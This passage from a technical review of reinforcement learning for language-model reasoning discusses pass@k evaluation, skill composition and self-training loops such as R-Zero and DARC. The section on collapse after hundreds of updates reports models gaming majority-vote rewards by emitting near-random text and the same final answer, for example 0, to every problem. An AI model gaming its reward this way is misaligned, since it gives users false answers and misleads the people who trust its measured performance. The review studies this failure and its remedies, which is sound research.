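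Token limits can also make models seem unable to solve problems that they can solve. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, most attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and pass@64 was 40.0%. With a limit of about 65,000, pass@64 was 96.7%.

Guessing can raise pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any model with a nonzero chance of being right, regardless of how it reaches the answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that lucky guesses can greatly inflate scores on AIME 2025. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large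 Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for this reason, but that range may end before the pass@k curves cross. Programming problems allow a larger k because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

### Base models that overtook their trained versions

The best-known use of the test is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The base and RLVR-trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

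The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results, and raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly.

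Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that each model still solved and read the solutions that reached the correct answer. On grade-school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. The curves also crossed on programming benchmarks, where guessing is much harder.

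The evidence is weaker for the paper's broader claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. It relies partly on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own solutions. But an average can hide a rare step. If the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the solution 10,000 times less likely.

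In reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a different metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. In practice, another language model judges the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested such judges by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Some of the changes may have been harmless, but the judge from the original proposal also accepted 71% of solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. A lead in CoT-Pass@K is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

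Later experiments have reproduced the pattern only sometimes. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary RL lowered pass@64, and Liang and colleagues found that it lowered pass@32 in their main run on Qwen3-4B. But it raised pass@16 when Qu and colleagues trained only on hard problems. The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of this difference.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, trained Nemotron-1.5B on about 4,000 problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts and, in a separate run, on about 4,000 that it solved at most once. Training on the easy problems lowered pass@k at large k below the original model's level. Training on the hard problems raised it, but the model learned slowly because so few attempts succeeded.

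Their own method adds the first half of a solution to the prompt for hard problems, then switches to the first quarter. The model learned faster this way than by training on the hard problems alone, and its pass@k at large k was as good or better. Without partial solutions in the prompt, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. The number of problems the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from five to two on AIME 2024 and from six to three on AIME 2025, and none of the remaining problems had been solved before.

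This contradicts any general rule that RLVR narrows the set of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't solve the six problems before, since a model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt fails 32 times in a row 38% of the time. The partial solutions also came from DeepSeek-R1, so the gain isn't purely due to the model itself.

### A task the model never solved

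*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more demanding test with DELTA, a set of programming tasks. One family of tasks adapts an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen programs in it before, but the prompt explains how it works.

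Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. If they were all equally hard, 12,800 failures would put its success rate below about 0.02%. GRPO with a reward only for passing every test made no progress, as expected. The researchers therefore trained in two stages:

1. The reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. This reward levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
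2. The reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then jumped to nearly 100%.

The final model solved every test problem, which goes well beyond making reliable any ability that appeared at the sampling budgets the researchers tried. Partial credit first moved the model from no successes to a few, as hints do in SAGE, though the second stage, ordinary RLVR, did work by reinforcing those rare successes. Each update used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% would give about one success every 13 updates. Like hints from a known solution, partial credit gives the model outside information about how close a failed program came to succeeding.

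The recipe didn't work on a harder family of tasks in the same language, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program passed them all. Easier tasks can replace partial credit, but only if they are related to the original tasks. Practice on recognising more general patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, but practice on the similarly difficult task of treating the tape as a binary number did not.

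Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), by contrast, found that partial credit for intermediate progress failed on a graph-search task that their model had never solved, as did incentives for varied attempts. Adding easier versions of the task worked, provided they weren't all very easy. Each result comes from a narrow set of artificial tasks, so neither partial credit nor easier versions are a dependable way to get a model to start learning a task it never solves.

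### Whether models learn to combine skills they already have

DELTA shows that RL can add an ability, but not what that ability consists of. Other experiments teach a model separate skills, then test whether RL teaches it to combine them. Training with sub-questions is also supposed to teach a model to combine skills.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, to Llama-3.1-8B. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas", and another sorts the letters, so "tiheas" becomes "aehist". The model first wrote solutions with the definitions in view, then trained on the correct ones with the definitions deleted, much as A²D's solver trains with its sub-questions deleted. In a second stage, the model practised either single functions or pairs of them, and the tests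 combined functions that had not appeared in that stage.

| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Extra practice on the separate skills was not enough, but RL on pairs of skills also helped with longer combinations. It improved performance on Countdown too, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, even though the second stage used only string problems. The model needed to have learned basic Countdown skills beforehand for this improvement to occur.

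With one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as k grew, as in Yue and colleagues' results. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, and argue that such gains are hard to see on benchmarks made up mostly of problems the base model can already solve.

A widening gap doesn't by itself prove that training added a skill. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The trained model's lead in the chance of solving it at least once grows from 1 percentage point with one attempt to 71 with 128 attempts and 90 with 1,024, then almost vanishes by 100,000. The curves can therefore look the same whether the skill was absent or extremely rare before training. The errors are more informative. On problems with three functions,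 more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs of functions, that mistake disappeared, and most failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, one rule at a time, then used RL to teach it to reduce a string to a target letter. They could check every step as well as the answer. With rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During RL it learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. It reused many such shortcuts on later problems.

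On the two hardest groups of problems, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some in 16. But the researchers define a hard problem as one whose ordinary step-by-step solution doesn't fit into 256 tokens, so the starting model might have solved many of these problems with a higher token limit. RL added the ability to compress known steps, which made the difference only because the limit was tight.

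The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, using four increasingly difficult sets of 40 problems. Every problem was too long for the ordinary method. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four sets within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. Every success used a valid shortcut. In seven of nine circuits, the trained model also used a shortcut it had never needed in training, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which suggests it had learned more than a list of shortcuts.

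In both projects, training that only imitated successful solutions did worse than RL. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that imitation also taught the model the invalid steps in solutions that succeeded by luck, whereas GRPO suppressed steps that were more common in failures. A²D's extra loss imitates successes in the same way, so it may also teach invalid steps, although A²D also runs GRPO on unguided attempts.

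It is still in dispute whether RL can teach a model to combine skills when it has seen no examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. RL helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains, but not at all if it had included only single problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs, which the model could probably solve occasionally, while chains of three or more may have produced no successes to learn from.

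The results are more consistent on the value of practising skills together. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed some skills from RL and found that restoring them inside combined problems helped substantially on deeper combinations, while restoring them as separate exercises helped little. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills. But the model still has to learn the separate skills somehow. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B reached 36.9% on the hardest test when it learned the separate skills before RL on combinations, compared with 10.5% when it imitated solutions to combined problems from the start.

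How well a model learns a type of solution also depends on how the parts fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during RL. Models learned to split the work evenly between subtasks before they learned long chains in which one subtask contains most of the work. They remained unreliable on some of these lopsided structures throughout training.

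Results outside these small artificial tasks are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Qwen3-4B did better on DELTA's programming tasks. After RL on separate features of a bouncing-ball simulation, such as gravity or a moving container, it wrote correct programs for 60–70% of problems that combined certain pairs of features, up from almost none. Sun, Cao and colleagues think this is because programs can combine features by merging code, whereas mathematics often requires a new line of reasoning. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one feeds into the next. RL on joined pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on the separate problems.

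This favours having the model practise sub-problems as part of solving the original problem. Jiang and colleagues' results also support this, since sub-problems helped Qwen3-4B-Base more when it solved them in sequence with the original problem than when it trained on them separately.

### The same test for sub-questions

Chen and colleagues say A²D aims to teach a model to combine knowledge it already has. Pass@k can test whether the model has that knowledge before any training. If a model's own sub-questions let it solve problems that it fails without them in the same number of attempts, it could already do the steps but lacked a way to choose or combine them.

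The evidence is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues found that sub-questions raised an untrained model's pass@k, but Liang and colleagues found that they lowered it for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Even a rise may come only from more varied prompts, as with DAC-RL. A fair control would therefore vary the prompt as much without splitting the problem, and would count the tokens used to write the sub-questions.

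A more direct check is to ask the model each sub-question separately. If a problem needs two steps and the model gets each right half the time, it should solve the whole problem about a quarter of the time, provided errors on the two steps are independent. A success rate of 2% would mean it has trouble combining steps it can do separately. The check requires sub-questions with known answers, which Jiang and colleagues' method supplies but A²D and DAC-RL don't.

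The results of two methods described earlier, A²D and SCRL, fit the view that training makes existing abilities reliable. A²D's trained solver mostly matched what the untrained model could do with sub-questions and several attempts, and SCRL's pass@64 barely changed. But A²D's results without sub-questions and SAGE's main results are all pass@1. *Composition-RL*'s results are also pass@1, averaged over eight attempts.

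Other results may show that training adds abilities. DAC-RL raised pass@32, but the trained model still had its sub-questions at test time. POPE and QuestA improved coverage without help at test time, but both relied on outside solutions in training. SOAR is the best candidate for adding abilities through self-generated help. Practice on invented problems roughly doubled pass@32 on hard problems the student had never seen, compared with training on hard problems alone. But 32 attempts are too few to distinguish a new ability from one the model already had but rarely showed.

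A stronger test of a decomposition method would plot curves for the untrained model without sub-questions, the untrained model with them, and the trained model without them. The curves would extend to about 1,000 attempts on new problems, preferably ones whose answers are programs. If the trained model's curve rose only as far as that of the untrained model with sub-questions, training would have taught the model to solve without sub-questions what it could already solve with them. If it stayed clearly higher, training would have added something that the model's own sub-questions could not bring out.

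## Long runs of self-training and how they fail

Few experiments with decomposition run long enough to show what happens when a model keeps learning from its own output. A²D makes a single pass, and SAGE's main runs stopped after 500 updates. Most of the evidence on longer runs comes from loops in which a proposer invents whole problems and a solver practises on them. An invented problem has no stored answer, so each loop needs a way to decide which attempts are right, and many of the failures start at that step.

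### Checking by execution and checking by vote

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to invent small programming tasks and solve them. Each task has a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one from the other two. In two of the three kinds of task, the model invents the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the stored answer doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning.

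Absolute Zero rewards its proposer by the same formula as SOAR's intrinsic teachers, 1 − s for any success rate s above 0, but it uses Python to confirm every success. Training only on the proposer's tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average math score by 15.2 points.

Python can't check most mathematics questions written in words. R-Zero uses a majority vote instead. Its proposer and solver start as copies of one model and take turns training. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, describe a round like this:

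1. The proposer writes a question, and the solver, with its weights fixed, answers it several times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label. Let v be the share of answers that match it.
3. If v is between 0.3 and 0.7, the proposer earns the smaller of v and 1 − v, minus a penalty for near-copies of other questions. Otherwise it earns nothing.
4. The trained proposer writes a large set of questions, and the loop keeps those with v in the same range.
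5. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer's reward peaks when half of the solver's answers agree. This is meant to favor questions at the edge of the solver's ability, but the labels for those questions are doubtful.

### How a vote reinforces errors

Suppose the solver gets a question right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote of three is right only if at least two of the three answers are:

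$$3(0.4)^2(0.6)+(0.4)^3=0.352$$

The label is therefore right 35% of the time, less often than a single answer. More votes lower this further, to 27% with nine votes and about 12% with 33. If each round of training lowered the solver's accuracy to that of a three-way vote, it would fall from 40% to 35%, 28%, 20% and then 10%. A question that starts at 60% would improve by the same amounts. R-Zero would typically keep the 40% question, since v is about 0.6, and give the proposer a reward of 0.4 out of a possible 0.5 for it.

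*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, for a single question, training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. The harm depends on wrong answers agreeing with each other. If a model gave the right answer 40% of the time and split the other 60% evenly among six wrong answers, the right one would usually win the vote.

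All the problems in a batch update the same weights, so training on one problem also changes the model's answers to the others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to an update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Updating the model on the whole batch's majority answers still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

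Self-training works as long as the errors on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting correct labels. Flipping 30% of them at random did not change the expected direction of the update, but flipping about the same share by a rule based on response length turned the update by more than 90 degrees, so it no longer moved the model in the correct direction.

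In their training runs, 20 updates on voted labels raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true labels. They raised the accuracy of a 64-way vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. Training on voted labels therefore mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, although it also corrected some wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set.

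### Collapse after hundreds of updates

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this kind of training for much longer. They took human-written mathematics problems, ignored the known answers and rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the majority of its 32 attempts. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched what it reached when trained with the known answers.

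On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept rising in training with known answers. Each update used 16 problems, so the model had gone through less than 60% of the set when accuracy peaked, and repeated practice on the same problems can't explain the fall. Training on MATH, one of the other sets, also collapsed, after more than two passes.

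The reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees that its attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example from a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 updates. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculates that 68.4 grams of sucrose are needed but then gives 0 as its final answer. All its attempts give 0, so they all earn the full reward.

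A habit of answering 0 causes the same error on every problem, so the errors wouldn't cancel across a batch. Their build-up may explain how a method that works for 20 updates can fail after 500. Wilson and colleagues found early signs of this, with errors from voting accumulating slightly faster over nine updates than unrelated errors would.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early. Known answers for 1% of the problems were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
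- Fixing the labels. Votes by the starting model, taken once before training, gave similar accuracy and made training much more stable. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that such labels push the model much less in the right direction than fresh votes do, even though they are nearly as accurate.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it did about as well as one trained with known answers on the full set. Choosing the problems with the most agreement worked too, and needs no answers.

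### Filtering problems and grounding rewards

Absolute Zero uses Python both to filter out bad tasks and to check answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two uses separately. They trained one Qwen3-4B-Base model for up to 700 updates, both to propose tasks and to solve them by predicting what a program would print. The filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any proposal in a readable format entered the pool.

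The grounded solver received its reward for matching Python's output, and the intrinsic solver for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The proposer received more reward when the solver failed more often. Failure meant not matching Python's output in the grounded version, and not matching the output the proposer itself had given in the intrinsic version.

Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in an artificial language with 15 operations, in which every program outputs a single integer. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The untrained model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

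| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71 | 61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67 | 63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67 | 60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

Every run with the filter improved, while every Python run without it ended near zero. Without the filter, an intrinsic reward led the solver's attempts to agree almost perfectly within about 200 updates, but almost all of them were wrong. With a grounded reward, the unfiltered pool filled with programs whose output depends on incidental details, such as how a decimal is displayed or Python's random ordering of stored items, so matching the stored output was no longer a reliable test of reasoning. The artificial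 language has no such programs, and its unfiltered grounded solvers stayed close to the untrained model's score.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable and that no reward is enough without one. The claim about rewards holds only where problems can be ambiguous, as their own artificial language shows. The claim about filters conflicts with the collapse on DAPO, a set of human-written problems, most of which should pass any reasonable filter. The filtered runs may have stayed stable because their KL penalty was ten times as strong as Shafayat and colleagues' usual setting, and because their tasks seem to have been easier, which makes the majority answer right more often.

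Of the two unfiltered Python runs with an intrinsic solver, the one with the grounded proposer collapsed faster, even though its proposer had better information. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which a solver's answers agree more easily, whether right or wrong. The evidence is a difference in speed between two runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, however, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 38% against 18%.

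They then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the filter, with both rewards intrinsic. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test of predicting outputs barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. That test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but fell to 0.4% with 40%. An average over a broader mix of tests stayed near its starting value at 40% and fell below it only with 70% admitted. A broad benchmark can therefore fail to show the almost complete loss of the skill that the loop is practising.

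One run used the strict filter for 150 updates and then admitted 5% of the rejected programs. It kept pace with the fully filtered run up to update 400, but by update 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, against 67.4% for the filtered run. This is hard to reconcile with the run that admitted 5% from the start and did almost no worse than the strict one. Runs may vary a good deal by chance, in which case the exact thresholds aren't reliable.

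The strict filter didn't keep the model improving either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool. The model learned quickly for the first 160 updates, learned more slowly while the solver practised on stored problems, and stopped improving at around update 440.

### A proposer with a moving target

A proposer that aims for the edge of the solver's ability also has to cope with that edge moving. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, analyse this in a model where the solver's ability is φ, a question's difficulty is τ, and the chance of success is

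$$\sigma(\varphi-\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\varphi-\tau)}}$$

The proposer's reward is highest when this chance is 1/2. Suppose φ is 0 and the questions have a difficulty of 0.5. The solver gets 38% of them right, so the reward pushes the proposer towards easier questions. After the solver trains, φ rises to 1 and the solver would get 62% of the old questions right, so the proposer should have made them harder.

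The theorem applies whenever the questions are harder than the solver's current ability but easier than its ability after the next update. In that case, any small enough step that raises the proposer's reward this round lowers it in the next. This explains why difficulty might lag or swing back and forth. It doesn't show that the solver gets worse, and the proposer can correct its course in the next round.

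To look for such swings, Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero and tested the solver from each round on questions from every round, grading against answers from DeepSeek-3.2. The third proposer wrote harder questions, the fourth wrote easier ones for every solver, and the fifth wrote harder ones again. Solvers averaged 44% accuracy on questions from their own round's proposer. R-Zero targets 50% agreement, and the agreed answer is sometimes wrong, so accuracy a little below 50% is roughly what it aims for.

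DARC trains the proposer and the solver one after the other, as A²D does with its roles. The proposer first learns to write questions about a given document at a requested difficulty, and a solver with fixed weights measures how difficult they are. The solver then trains on the finished questions, from easy to hard. The labels come from a vote among answers the solver gives with the document in view, but in training it sees only the question. SAGE similarly shows its hint writer a solution that the solver doesn't see.

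DARC raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 10.9 points across three starting models. It also did better than SPICE, which trains both roles together, when SPICE had the same documents, so the documents alone can't explain DARC's advantage. The comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from training the roles in turn and how much from the better labels.

### The proposer's early loss of variety

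Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that the proposer settled on a few types of question almost immediately. Between the first and second rounds, their measure of the questions' average difficulty rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with Qwen3-4B and from 0.71 to 0.92 with Qwen3-8B. Both second-round values exceed the 0.7 limit for the solver's training problems. The variety in the questions' meanings levelled off just as early. Measures based on repeated wording did not detect this because the proposer kept rewording the questions. R-Zero's penalty for near-copies also compares wording, so it would miss most of the repetition.

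One remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's possible tokens in each batch, but never the few that the format needs. A template that worked in one batch will probably lack some of its words in the next, so the proposer can't rely on it. This kept the questions more varied throughout training.

The table gives the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after the last round. In these experiments, the solver trained on the proposer's stated answers instead of the vote.

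| Model | Untrained | No dropout | 15% of tokens removed | 25% of tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Ordinary co-training barely helped the larger model, but removing 25% of the tokens added 4.4 points. About 70% of that gain comes from AMC and AIME 2025, two small benchmarks whose scores vary a lot between runs. The smaller model gained one point from the milder setting and lost almost two from the stronger one. The results suggest that more varied questions help, but they don't establish a setting that works for every model.

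Dineen and colleagues also tested the proposers as solvers. The 8-billion-parameter proposers scored 38.4% and 38.8%, no better than the untrained model, so learning to write hard questions didn't help the model answer them. SOAR's teachers gave the same result.

### Learnable information and the plateau

Two papers explain plateaus by how much a model can still learn from the data it produces. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, start from the shortest description of a set of data X. It consists of a predictive model P and whatever P fails to predict:

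$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the model's own description, and P must be within a fixed limit on size and computation. The learnable information, or epiplexity, is |P*|. A page of random digits has almost none because no model can shorten it, and a page that repeats one sum also has almost none because a tiny model describes it completely. Worked problems that share a non-obvious method have more.

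The researchers train a model on the data once and record its error in predicting each token just before it learns from that token. They then subtract the error that remains after training. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the model had to learn.

Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only if this quantity rises from round to round. It fluctuated wildly when they ran self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, which fits the plateaus, but they didn't test whether a loop would keep improving if the quantity rose steadily. They also acknowledge that a model may learn structure that is useless for the task.

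Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a different quantity that is easier to compute. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from round t − 1. They then measure how poorly it predicts the text of each round, using the average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. The learnable information gain of round t is

$$C_t=\ell(D_t)-\ell(D_{t-1})$$

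If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, this works out as

$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

where P is the distribution of a round's text and H is its entropy. The first term measures how far the new data differs from the old, and the rest measures the change in variety.

A gain near zero suggests that the new round resembles the old one, so further training would mostly repeat what the model already does. But the gain can also be zero when the questions have narrowed drastically. If one round spreads evenly over four types of question and the next uses only one of them, the first term is 2 bits and the change in entropy is −2 bits, which add up to zero. A round of gibberish would have a large positive gain. A low gain is therefore a better reason to stop training than a high gain is to continue.

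Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows results on 500 problems the model had not trained on.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

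The paper puts the start of the decline at round 9, but the model had already lost almost five points by round 8. Pass@1 and pass@8 both fell, so the model wasn't just becoming more reliable and less varied.

Across six methods, the gain fell below a warning level, set at 10% of its first-round value, one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best checkpoint. This stopping rule is useful when no known answers are available. With even a small set of them, it's simpler to measure accuracy directly, as Shafayat and colleagues did.

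A loop can keep improving past the third or fourth round. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, the average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five. Five rounds are too few to show whether it would have avoided R-Zero's later decline.

### Stronger outside checks

Two projects from autumn 2026 used checks from outside the model on the work of both the proposer and the solver. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, trained agents in simulated households, science laboratories and phone apps. The proposer must carry out a task itself before setting it for the solver. As it works, it marks the sub-tasks it has completed, such as picking up an object, and the software saves the state of the environment at each one. The solver earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the task, and otherwise earns the fraction of those saved states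 that it reached.

With sub-tasks, failed attempts can earn different rewards, which gives GRPO something to learn from. If all eight attempts fail and each is equally likely to have completed none or one of the sub-tasks, the chance that they all earn the same reward is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or under 1%. Without sub-tasks, eight failed attempts always earn the same reward. In the app environment, the share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22%, compared with 39% without sub-tasks.

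The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the solver completed.

| Training | Household | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes tasks without acting | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Proposer carries out its tasks | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Carries them out and marks sub-tasks | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

Adding sub-tasks changes both the solver's reward and the tasks the proposer writes, so the last row doesn't show how much of the effect comes from partial credit. In SCRL, which also checks intermediate answers, nearly all of the gain remained when the verifier checked only the final answer. Partial credit may matter more in these environments, where a task can require many dependent actions.

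*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to planning problems, such as deciding how much of each product to make with limited machine time. The proposer writes the problem in words, as equations and as code. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, computes the best value from the equations. The solver is given only the words and must write its own equations and code. It gets partial credit for valid but incorrect work.

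To keep the range of problems from narrowing, the loop stores earlier problems and limits how many can share the same structure. It also discards new problems that the solver always or never gets right. The full method averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 72.9% without the store and 68.0% with all-or-nothing rewards for the solver.

Training only the solver gave 75.1%, so training the proposer as well added 6.5 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that one role can help the other. The improvement may come from better problems, from the shared weights, or from both. Skills may carry over between the roles because this proposer, unlike R-Zero's, has to write correct equations and code, which is most of the solver's job.

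These checks can miss mismatches between a problem's description and its verified answer. Gurobi confirms the answer to the equations, but nothing confirms that the words describe the same problem. In Explorer-Zero, the saved state proves that the outcome is reachable, but the filter only checks that the proposer encountered everything the description names. Discarding problems that the solver never gets right should remove some of the mismatches in the planning problems.

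The runs were also too short to show whether the remedies prevent late collapse. The planning model trained for 15 rounds of 64 problems, or 960 in all. Liu, Belli and colleagues ran self-play for 200 updates to prepare a model for human-written tasks.

### What carries over to problems with known answers

Known answers prevent the most extreme failures. A model that answers 0 to everything earns almost no reward, and the stored answer doesn't change however many attempts agree on a wrong one. In the DAPO runs, training with known answers kept improving the model after voting had begun to fail. A fixed set of problems also acts as a filter, because the solver's practice can't drift towards ambiguous questions. For the original problems, A²D, DAC-RL and SAGE therefore have both safeguards that Pu and colleagues tested.

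The sub-questions have neither safeguard. The final answer is the only check on whether they make sense and whether the solver answers them correctly. A decomposer could settle on a few templates, as R-Zero's proposer did, and A²D's advice to apply set theory and set up equations is already close to a template. DAC-RL's sub-problems disappeared until the researchers required at least three. But the damage should be smaller than in R-Zero. A solver given useless sub-questions still has a sound problem to practise on, so at worst the method should become ordinary RLVR that uses more compute.

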